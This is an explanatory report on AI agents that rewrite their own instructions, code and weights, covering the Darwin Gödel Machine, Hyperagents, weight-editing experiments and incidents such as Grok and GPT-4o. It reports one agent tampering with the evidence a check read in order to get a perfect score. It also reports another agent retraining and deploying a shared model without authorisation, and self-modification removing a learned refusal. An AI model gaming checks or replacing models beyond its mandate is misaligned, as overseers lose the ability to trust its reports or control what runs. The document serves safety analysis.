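OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. It initially thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is good evidence that changes which look fine separately can cause problems together, even when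 a well-resourced developer chooses them, tests them and has time to think.

By Sunday OpenAI was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about another 24 hours because the company did not want to destabilise the service. About five days passed between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. OpenAI had a good copy of the old model and strong reasons to hurry, so many companies would probably take longer. Restoring the model did not undo the effects of any bad advice that users had already followed.

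Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, changed faster. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the xAI statement that gives the times. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update to code that feeds into Grok restored outdated instructions. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted. xAI's staff noticed that morning and began to investigate. They disabled the chatbot 16 hours after the update went live, which would have been about 3 p.m.

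xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three passages, about 55 words in all. One was an instruction not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. None mentioned Jews or Hitler, and the last two would do little harm in many chatbots. But when Grok answered a hateful thread, the instruction to match its tone led Grok to add more hateful content.

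Those 55 words may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend xAI had also told Grok, in its public instructions, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote in a July 12 post reproduced by Maginative (2025) that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. If Musk was right, the same lines might have affected another model much less. The incident is still a warning about self-description files, since an agent that is allowed to edit its own file can write itself three such lines in a second. It is reassuring, though, that xAI could find the lines and delete them, which nobody can do so neatly with a change to the weights.

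### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had only minutes to deal with its software problem, compared with the hours or days people had with the chatbots. In 2012 the firm accounted for about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. It used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sets out what went wrong.

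The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician then missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code to them, and nobody checked.

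After the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, orders carrying the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending smaller orders because it could not detect that the original ones were complete. The router ran out of control for about 45 minutes, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million on them.

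From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but it held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no automatic control to stop the router when the firm's losses or positions grew too large.

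In one attempted repair, Knight's engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well. A rollback is safe only if the older version can handle current conditions. If a self-modifying agent's tools and data have changed since Monday, restoring Monday's version may create a combination that nobody has tested.

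People caused the fault in Knight's router through ordinary carelessness, and the SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented it. The router did not modify itself and contained no AI in the modern sense, so the case is not evidence that self-modification is dangerous. It does show how much a faulty change can cost when software acts faster than people can diagnose the problem, even if they notice it almost at once. For an agent that can spend money, an automatic spending limit might do more good than a faster reviewer.

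### From these cases to modern AI

None of these cases is a clear example of rapid self-directed mutation in a widely used system. Eurisko chose its own changes, but it worked slowly and Lenat checked on it regularly. Many people used the chatbots, but people wrote the updates to GPT-4o and Grok, and Tay's case is ambiguous. These cases can support separate steps of the argument in the previous section, but they cannot show what would happen if all the steps occurred together.

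These cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because companies and regulators investigate the changes that go wrong, and nobody writes an official report on an update that worked. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and describes withdrawing only one. Five updates are too few for a reliable estimate, although a failure rate of one in five would be alarming. Some of the other updates may also have had faults that went unnoticed.

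Most of the failures that people caught were conspicuous. Grok praised Hitler in public, Knight's positions reached billions of dollars, and H59 had a suspiciously high score. If H59 had taken credit for only one conjecture in ten, its score might have risen to a believable level, and Lenat might never have looked at it. An agent that gradually became a little less careful about approvals would be even harder to spot.

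Lenat blamed the failure of Eurisko's edits to its control code partly on the program's inadequate mastery of programming. Those bugs accidentally limited how far Eurisko could change, because it kept breaking itself. Today's agents can rewrite their own code and keep working. This could make them safer, because they should break themselves less often than Eurisko did, or more dangerous, because a harmful edit that runs without an error causes no crash to alert anyone.

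## How do AI agents rewrite their own instructions and code?

Eurisko kept breaking itself when it edited its own control code. An agent built on a modern language model is better equipped to edit itself, because it can use the same tools it ordinarily uses to read and write other documents and programs. Within the agent's scaffold, changes to instructions are the fastest and least risky, followed by changes to memory and tools, and then changes to source code.

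### Instructions and memory

An agent's self-description file is the easiest thing for it to change. When the agent concludes from its work that an instruction should be different, it saves a new version of the file, which the scaffold loads at the next session. The edit takes seconds and applies to every later session until someone changes it back. If the refund agent had put its rule about unnecessary steps in this file, the model would have read the rule before dealing with each customer.

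An agent usually reads only part of its memory at a time. The scaffold stores the notes the agent writes. Later, a search picks out the notes that look relevant to the current task, and the model reads them along with the request. A note affects behaviour only when the search finds it, so a tester could run hundreds of cases without triggering a harmful one.

An agent can save a note about as quickly as it can edit a file. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes timestamped memory entries from an agent at Meta that was improving a program for predicting whether conferences would accept research papers. At 00:43 on 7 January 2026, the agent noted which earlier versions had done best. At 01:03 it recorded that the latest version had got worse and was predicting acceptance for 94% of papers, which it blamed on an over-correction. Less than three minutes later, it recorded a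 fix.

In many research systems, a second model writes the edits. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, describe the loop formally. They write the agent after step t as (f, H_t), where f is the frozen model and H_t is the harness, another word for the scaffold. The agent attempts a batch of tasks and leaves a record, D_t. A model called the evolver, e, reads the record and proposes an edit, ΔH_t, which the system applies:

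ΔH_t = e(H_{t−1}, D_t)

H_t = Apply(H_{t−1}, ΔH_t).

The loop then repeats with the edited agent. Each edit affects how the agent behaves on the next batch, and therefore the evidence for the next edit.

These equations include no check between proposing an edit and applying it. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) adds one. One agent runs the tasks, another finds the failures, a third proposes edits, and a fourth accepts only those that pass checks on quality and performance. The system saves each accepted version so that an operator can restore an earlier one. *SkillClaw* (2026) pools sessions from many agents and uses them to update the agents' skills, or saved procedures. A useful lesson from one user's session can then help everyone, but a bad one could spread just as widely.

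### Tools and source code

To make a tool, an agent writes a script, tests it, saves it, and adds a description so that later sessions can find it. This might take a few minutes for a short script. The tool has no effect until the model uses it, and weaker models often don't use the tools they have. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak model, loaded the available skills only about 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. A faulty tool might therefore go unused for months and cause problems only after the developer upgrades the model.

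The scaffold's source code determines what the model sees, which tools it can call and when it stops. An agent that edits this code usually works on a copy, because a mistake in the running program could stop the agent before it finishes the edit. It then starts the copy as a new agent and tests it. The whole new version persists, including any faults the tests missed. One change can take hours if the testing is thorough.

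### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, an idea of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. For most changes to a real AI system, nobody can produce such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

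1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt another 140.
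5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent does not have to outperform its parent to be kept. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that later changes can branch off from any agent in the archive, which helps the search avoid getting stuck with a mediocre design. A bad edit may also help lead to a good one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

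The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent gets a weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of picking an agent is its weight divided by the total for the archive. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solved 50% of its tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The second solved 40% and has no children, which gives it a weight of 0.27. The third solved 20%, has no children either, and gets 0.05. The system picks the second agent about 65% of the time, the first 24% and the third 11%. Even a poor agent keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

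Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real Python projects, while Polyglot covers several programming languages. They also ran versions with one part changed or removed. The best agent from each solved the following shares of tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
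| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the fourth row, the most relevant to self-modification, the starting agent wrote all the edits. The score on SWE-bench Verified still nearly doubled, so a good part of the gain didn't depend on agents getting better at changing themselves. The remaining 11 points of the gain suggest that improved agents did write better edits. The last row shows that the method works poorly without an archive. This setup is also the closest to an ordinary deployed agent, which has only one current version and keeps editing it.

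The headline scores are probably slightly too high, because the system used the same tasks to choose its best agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the agent had not seen, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. That improvement is smaller than on the 50 tasks in the table, but still large. Most of the edits that Zhang and colleagues describe were changes a human engineer might have made. The agents learned to replace a few lines of a file without rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

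Some of the edits suited one model better than another. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5%, while the starting agent scored 19.0%. But Zhang and colleagues had tested agents in the Polyglot run with OpenAI's o3-mini, and when they switched the best of those agents to either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point. So a developer who upgrades the model under a self-modified scaffold can't assume that the old changes will still help.

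A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per new agent. It produced a new agent every 4.2 hours on average, fewer than six a day, so one diligent person could probably have read every change. A rough calculation suggests that testing accounted for about three-quarters of the cost, since 60 tasks cost about $350 and 51% of the new agents passed the first stage. Testing less would therefore make self-modification faster and cheaper.

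Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents, although they were measuring coding ability. Separate tests, covered in a later section, are needed to show whether safe behaviour survives this sort of editing. But in another experiment, they saw an agent satisfy a measure without fixing the underlying fault. They had asked the system to stop the model from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 legitimately. Another reached a perfect score after only two edits by interfering with the evidence that the check relied on.

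This resembles the problem with Eurisko's H59, a rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries, except that here the agent could not reach the scoring code but could still change what that code read. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were left visible. Hiding a check evidently helps, but an operator also has to protect the logs and other records that the check uses.

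### Two other coding agents

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, also from 2025, works in a similar way but always builds on its best version so far. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), a blog post, reports that the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. This looks slightly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, but the two systems ran under different conditions. When Zhang and colleagues imitated the approach in their own set-up, it reached 39.7% (third row of the table). They have an obvious interest in the comparison, but it does keep the model and tasks the same.

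Live-SWE-agent changes its scaffold while it works on a task. It starts with little more than a command line and may, for example, write a tool for the bug in front of it. The same blog post gives its score as 77.4%. Nobody can test such a change before the agent uses it, because the agent makes it during the task. These untested changes can add up to drift only if they last, for example because an operator saves the tools for reuse. If Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, the next task starts from the version that people tested.

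The scores from 2025 are out of date, because the models behind them are old and OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Comparisons between versions of one system are still informative, because any faults in the benchmark affected all the versions.

### Agents that edit their own editing procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents' code, but the agents could not change the step that diagnosed failures and proposed improvements, which people had written. Hyperagents removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent is part of the program, so it can also edit itself. The meta agent's first instruction, reproduced in Mintlify's documentation of the code, is to "modify any part of the codebase".

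Zhang and colleagues ran this system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once, predicting whether conferences accepted papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. Median accuracy on new papers rose from 0 to 71%, but the first agent scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A program that accepted nearly every paper would be right about half the time, and a program people had designed to review papers scored 63%. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand reached 59%, but the difference between it and the hyperagents was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that agents can do this adaptation without people than that they do it better.

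The hyperagents also built features nobody had asked for, including a persistent memory and a tracker that compared the scores of each version. One detected that its program was accepting 99% of papers, and after a correction, accuracy rose from 49% to 63%. This is further evidence that the risk per change can fall with experience, at least for faults that show up in the score.

To test whether the editing itself had improved, Zhang and colleagues gave evolved meta agents the unfamiliar job of writing programs to grade solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They froze the meta agents and allowed each 50 attempts. The median accuracy was 63%, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. When they transferred the two parts of the hyperagents separately, the evolved meta agents gained 62 percentage points and the evolved task agents only 10, so the system had learned something general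 about how to make edits.

However, it had started from a very low base, and the advantage didn't last. When the researchers let everything keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those starting from scratch reached 61%, which is not a significant difference. Progress also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement, which the intelligence explosion Good predicted would need.

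Exo is a framework for building agents that can similarly change themselves while running. According to Summify's summary of a talk about it, OpenClaw lets people extend an agent with plugins, whereas Exo aims to let the agent change all of its own components, including how it assembles the model's context, what counts as a skill, and its internal policies. The agent can see, edit and rebuild its own code, and the harness can roll back changes.

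Rollback is a sensible protection against rebuilds that crash, but not against faults that go unnoticed, like the refund agent's. Giving an agent access to policies also gives up more control than giving it access to tools, because a policy may be the only instruction against using a tool in a certain way.

### Do stronger models write better edits?

Lin and colleagues tested whether stronger models write much better edits to agents, which would mean that each new generation of models speeds up self-modification. Seven models wrote edits for the same three agents, using the same instructions and tasks. They edited the agents' skills and, on one of the three benchmarks, also their prompts and memories. The gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark, and no model was consistently the best. Qwen3-235B's edits added the most on SWE-bench Verified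 (8.2 points) and the least on a benchmark of tool use (0.6 points). On the third benchmark, edits by the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, added 3.8 points, while those by the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 added only 2.3.

In one case, an agent running on Opus kept leaving out a step in a data-processing task. Lin and colleagues compared the skills these two models wrote to correct this. Both skills fixed the problem, and they set out the same procedure in different words. Spotting a missing step in a log may be too easy to reveal a difference between a small model and a large one.

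The model that used the edits made more difference than the editor. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest gain from any of three editors was 4.4 points for the weak Qwen3-32B, 19.3 for the mid-level Qwen3-235B and 2.6 for Opus. Weak models often failed to load the skills or lost track of them during long tasks. Opus already scored well, so it had less room to improve.

These results count against a simple version of the runaway argument, in which a smarter model writes better edits, which make it smarter still. But they cover short pieces of guidance, and a strong model might have a larger advantage in redesigning thousands of lines of source code. They also do not conflict with the Hyperagents results, because Lin and colleagues varied the model while keeping the editing procedure fixed, and the transfer experiment did the reverse. Together, the two studies suggest that a better procedure may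 help more than a better model.

The findings are mixed for anyone overseeing these systems. Self-editing may not suddenly become more powerful as models improve, but a small, cheap model can already do it usefully. Lin and colleagues measured only whether edits helped with tasks, so a small model's edits could still be less safe than a large one's.

### What the agents could not change

The model stayed frozen in all these experiments. An agent can give its model better tools and instructions, but these are of limited help if the model cannot follow a long argument. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine as inherently limited by its model. A frozen model also makes recovery easier, because an operator only has to restore files.

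In the main Hyperagents experiments, the agents also could not edit the evaluator, the task data or the outer loop, which is the program that chooses parents, starts each round and ends the run after a fixed number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed partly for safety and partly to stop agents from gaming the evaluation. In a side experiment, they let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The agents' rules gave an average score of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the human-written rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant. This suggests that letting agents edit the outer loop would not yet change performance much, but it would remove a safeguard.

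With these parts fixed, the experiments fall well short of the kind of rapid self-directed mutation that would endanger the public. Every new version was a candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. It faced a test it could not rewrite, and each run ended at a point the researchers had set in advance. The systems satisfy the second of the five premises, because they make new versions of themselves, but not the fifth, because nobody was relying on those versions.

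Agents in everyday use may have fewer of these limits. A personal assistant that edits its own instructions and memory usually has a frozen model, but its edits need not pass a benchmark before the next conversation, and it need not have an outer loop that stops it after 80 changes. Its edits are much shallower than a hyperagent's, but they affect real messages and real money. An operator could test each edit before it takes effect, but testing was the main expense in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and a company that lets its agent edit itself to save money may not want to pay for it.

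## Can a model change its own weights without being told to?

The agents in the previous section rewrote almost everything around the model but did not change the model itself. Other systems have changed weights, but in most of these experiments researchers told them to. In one, people asked a coding agent only to fix an application's wrong answers, and the agent retrained the model it was running on.

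### Why a weight change is harder to check

A model's weights determine how it reads everything, including its instructions. Suppose the refund agent's instructions tell it to ask a person before paying a large refund. If the agent deletes that line, anyone who compares the old and new files can see what was removed. If it instead fine-tunes its model on a thousand conversations in which customers got their money quickly, the line stays in the file, but the model may obey it less often. The model may also become ruder to customers or worse at arithmetic. Comparing the old and new weights would show a huge number of slightly different values, but not which of them affect refunds.

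The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Before Fan and colleagues asked a model to repair a damaged copy of itself, they tested how much damage would break it. They overwrote the same eight rows of one matrix (a grid of weights) with random noise at three strengths, and collected 96 answers to easy maths problems each time. The intact model got 67 right. With noise 20 times as large as the usual spread of those weights, it got 68. At 60 times it got 64, and at 200 times it got none. They found the breaking point by running the model, and the maths problems didn't test how the damage affected its politeness or honesty.

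An operator who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them. A copy of a model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes and costs little to store. But the operator usually has to undo the whole change or none of it, because nobody can pick out the part of a fine-tuned model that handles, say, refunds and restore only that.

### Models that write their own training data

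In 1993 Jürgen Schmidhuber described, as a thought experiment, a neural network that could learn to change its own weights and improve its method of changing them. According to Synced's *Toward Self-Improving Neural Networks* (2022), his team later built a practical version. As it runs, the network produces small changes to its own weights and sets how strongly to apply them. It did better than the same network with self-modification switched off. But its designers built it to change its own weights, and an ordinary language model has no mechanism for doing so.

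A language model can write text, however, and text is what developers use to fine-tune language models. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used this to build SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own lessons. When the aim is to learn the facts in a new passage, SEAL works like this:

1. The model reads the passage.
2. It writes a "self-edit", which here is a list of statements that follow from the passage. If the passage said that a bridge opened in 1932 after nine years of work, the model might write that construction began in about 1923.
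3. SEAL fine-tunes the model on these statements, which produces an updated version.
4. The updated version answers questions about the passage without being able to see it.
5. SEAL repeats steps 2 to 4 with other self-edits, rewards the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more like it.

In symbols, step 3 is θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where θ is the original weights, SE is the self-edit and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples. An inner loop changes what the model knows, and an outer loop around it changes how well the model writes lessons for itself.

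Fine-tuning the model on its own material raised its accuracy on the questions from 33.5% to 47.0%, a larger gain than fine-tuning it on material written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on visual puzzles, where the model had to choose how to vary a few examples and how long and how fast to train on them. After the model practised writing self-edits, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the test had only eight puzzles with five self-edits each, which makes 29 successes in 40 attempts. The researchers had also picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right training, and human-designed settings still did better.

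As SEAL's training continued, results from earlier versions of the model went out of date, much as old test reports do, because a self-edit that helped one version might not help the next. SEAL therefore scored every self-edit on the current version, which is easy when the score comes from a few questions about a passage.

People chose the passages, wrote the questions and designed both loops. The model chose only the content of the lessons, but that content can still matter for safety. MEXC News' *Self-Evolving AI Agents Can ‘Unlearn’ Safety, Study Warns* describes similar declines in safety when agents fine-tuned themselves on data they had generated, which the next section discusses.

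### Editing the weights by hand

In fine-tuning, a standard algorithm calculates how to adjust each weight. In November 2026, two groups of researchers instead had a language model work out the new values itself.

Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first published their results in a blog post. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that tended to repeat itself. The small model had reached its limit of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 85 of 96 trial answers, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Astra traced the repetition to a signal that two of the model's layers were producing, and weakened that signal by changing 131,072 weights, or about 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose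 from 7.9% to 48.1%. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to Inc. Russia.

Astra practised only on maths problems, but the small model's score on a test of following instructions also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%. This side effect was welcome and probably unsurprising, since a model that gets stuck repeating itself will do badly at most things. But training for one kind of task could also have unwanted effects on others.

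The method seems to remove obstacles more than it adds ability. When Astra tried to improve another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself, the score on MATH-500 rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports that Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford University who was not involved, thinks Astra could probably edit other models only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. According to the article, the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra. It also reports that Astra worked out, from the weights alone, that one network had learned to play the video game Pong. If models could do this with much larger networks, which is a long way off, inspectors could rely less on testing.

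Astra was editing another model, but Fan and colleagues had a model edit its own weights. They used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights. The opening message told the model that the weights were its own and asked it to become better at competition maths by changing them. It received its graded answers to 256 practice problems and a programming workspace where it could read and replace weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or examine its internal activity. The software blocked all training methods and internet access. During a session, the edits affected only the test runs, so the model doing the reasoning stayed the same.

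In the first version of the experiment, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. One session ended with a withdrawal. In the next, the model noticed that 96% of the answers it finished were correct, but that it ran out of tokens on 80.5% of the problems. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and looked for a direction, or pattern, that separated them. Weakening this pattern in a late layer made things worse, so it tried an early one. Its final edit changed two matrices in layer 8 according to the rule

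W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W,

where W is a matrix of weights and u is the direction. This removes 5% of whatever the matrix contributes along u and leaves everything else alone. Accuracy on problems the model had never seen rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. If the edit had done nothing, a gain this large would have turned up by chance about 4% of the time.

The second version added a check before submission. The software tested the model's edit once on practice problems that the model could not see, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions and submitted it in the other three. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by an automated newsroom, lists the gains from the three submitted edits as 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance. The largest was from 57.2% to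 63.8% accuracy on 490 unseen problems. The model answered each problem eight times, so this is about 260 more correct answers out of 3,920.

The best edit, also one of the simplest, added 0.5 to the same setting in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. The careful search for a direction in layer 8 had gained only 1.1 points. The model can examine itself in some detail, but its largest gain came from what looks more like a coarse adjustment.

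The accuracy of the model in use only rose over the eight sessions, as Fan and colleagues emphasise. This is weaker evidence of continuing self-improvement than it sounds, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not build on each other. Even without compounding, three different gains in a random order will be in ascending order one time in six. To show that self-editing compounds, researchers would have to let each edited model carry out the next edit, which Fan and colleagues suggest as future work.

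### How smaller models broke themselves

The three smaller models in the same family did much worse. The model with 2 billion weights never made an edit. About 90% of its code failed to run, and one of its outputs described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The model with 4 billion weights tested its edits 17 times, and each time the edited version solved none of the problems, while the original solved 40% to 50%. It kept adding edits until it had changed 240 matrices and other blocks of weights, then withdrew them all near the end.

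The 9-billion-weight model is more worrying for anyone who relies on a system to check its own changes. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so no edit could lower its score. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

Even the largest model missed some damage it had caused. In a separate task, the researchers gave it a copy of itself that they had broken by overwriting those eight rows with noise. It correctly identified the damaged matrix and limited the extreme values there, but it also adjusted 19 healthy matrices. The copy's accuracy rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model's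 own tests compared the repaired copy with the broken one, and almost any repair looks good against a score of zero. A company that lets an agent choose the tests for its own changes would risk the same mistake.

Each of the smaller models had only one complete session on its own weights, and a second attempt might have gone differently, so the experiments do not establish that models acquire the ability to edit themselves somewhere between 9 and 27 billion weights. The experiments also covered only one family of models. The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November 2026, but the paper had appeared only ten days earlier, too recently for the lack of a replication to count against the result. The paper had also not been through peer review. The details of the method are public and each session needs only a few hours on one graphics processor, so other groups should be able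 to check the result fairly soon.

The study measured accuracy and whether answers finished, but not whether the edited model still refused harmful requests. Fan and colleagues recommend evaluating every self-made model for safety and having a person confirm it before use. They also point out that each edit is a short program that people can read and reverse. This is an advantage over fine-tuning. A reviewer could understand "add 0.5 to this setting in every layer" in a few seconds, but would still have to run the model to find out what else had changed.

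### An agent that decided to retrain its model

All of these systems changed weights because people asked them to. Irregular, the security company behind the experiments mentioned in the first section, studied whether an agent would do so without being asked, as part of ordinary maintenance.

Irregular set up a system with two instances of one open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download). One instance powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application was supposed to translate plain-language requests, such as a request for a new column showing each item's rating minus 1.09, into queries in a made-up language called kelp. It initially scored 0% on the test queries. Both instances loaded their weights from the same saved copy.

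The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training software, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new version, so it could try to improve the software around the model or change the model itself. It identified the model, which it shared with the application, as the source of the errors, then fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. The application then used the retrained model, as would every new instance of the coding agent.

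Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application. The choice also depended strongly on the agent's capability. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

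This pattern looks like ordinary engineering judgement. Fine-tuning is a standard way to teach a model an unfamiliar format, and an engineer with the same tools and vague request might have done the same. Nothing here suggests that the agent was trying to preserve or strengthen itself. But an engineer would probably have realised that other services used the same model, and would have told somebody before replacing it. The agent was told what result people wanted but not how to achieve it, as is true of most instructions.

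The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in real companies. Irregular gave the agent access to the weights, the training software and the deployment tools, and many companies would not. A company that pays to use a model over the internet usually doesn't have the weights. The setup is realistic for companies that run an open model on their own machines, since it is cheaper to run one capable model for several jobs than a separate model for each. For now, the update is also hard to complete, which offers some protection, as Eurisko's bugs once did.

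Irregular also demonstrated two harms that such an update can cause. The retrained model could absorb sensitive information and repeat it after losing access to the source. In another demonstration, self-modification removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model, including those that had nothing to do with kelp. These demonstrations show that the harms are possible, but not how common they would be. The leak would be especially hard to clean up. If an agent copies a customer's details into a text file, somebody can delete the file, but once the details are in the weights, the safest remedy is to go back to an older model.

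Irregular recommends that the operator decide in advance whether an agent's job includes changing the model and, if it does, that somebody evaluate and approve the new model before it goes into service. Controlling only training or only deployment could miss the problem, because an agent may have legitimate reasons to do either. A coding agent, for example, may need to run training experiments and release repaired software. Together, these permissions let it replace the model without anyone having authorised the change.

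In the kelp system, an operator could follow this advice by letting the agent train models but not release them, or by making the shared weights read-only. Keeping a separate copy of the model for each job would also help, because a repair to the application could not then alter the agent that made it. Separate copies would take more computing power, and they would not stop the agent from damaging the application. The evaluation is the hardest part to do well. The model would have passed a test on kelp queries. To find the missing refusal, the operator would have had to test refusals too, even though the model was supposed to have learned only about kelp.

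### Weight updates in released products

As of November 2026, there seems to be no public example of a leading AI developer letting a released general-purpose model update its own weights continuously. Developers update the models behind their products, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but people decide when to train and what to release. Ren and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that self-improving agents were moving from research prototypes into deployed systems, but they count agents with frozen weights as self-improving.

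The closest claims from developers are about models that help with their own development before release. The Chinese company MiniMax describes M2.7 as its first model to take a deep part in its own evolution. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the model helped improve its own training process. In one internal experiment, it worked without help for more than 100 rounds to improve a model's coding performance. In each round it analysed failures, changed code, tested the result and decided whether to keep it. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its own tests and says it expects development to move gradually towards full autonomy. The process was fast and largely self-directed, but it happened during development, when the company could still test the finished model before release.

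Outsiders might not notice if a developer started to change weights in a released product. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deliberately make its Fable 5 model less effective for a small share of requests, which it estimated at about 0.03% of traffic. The methods included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small number of weights. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, objected that the model would silently corrupt its answers, and later added that Anthropic had backed down after an outcry from researchers. Although this would have been a developer update rather than self-modification, customers would have been using a model that behaved differently from the one they had tested, and they knew about the plan only because Anthropic had published it.

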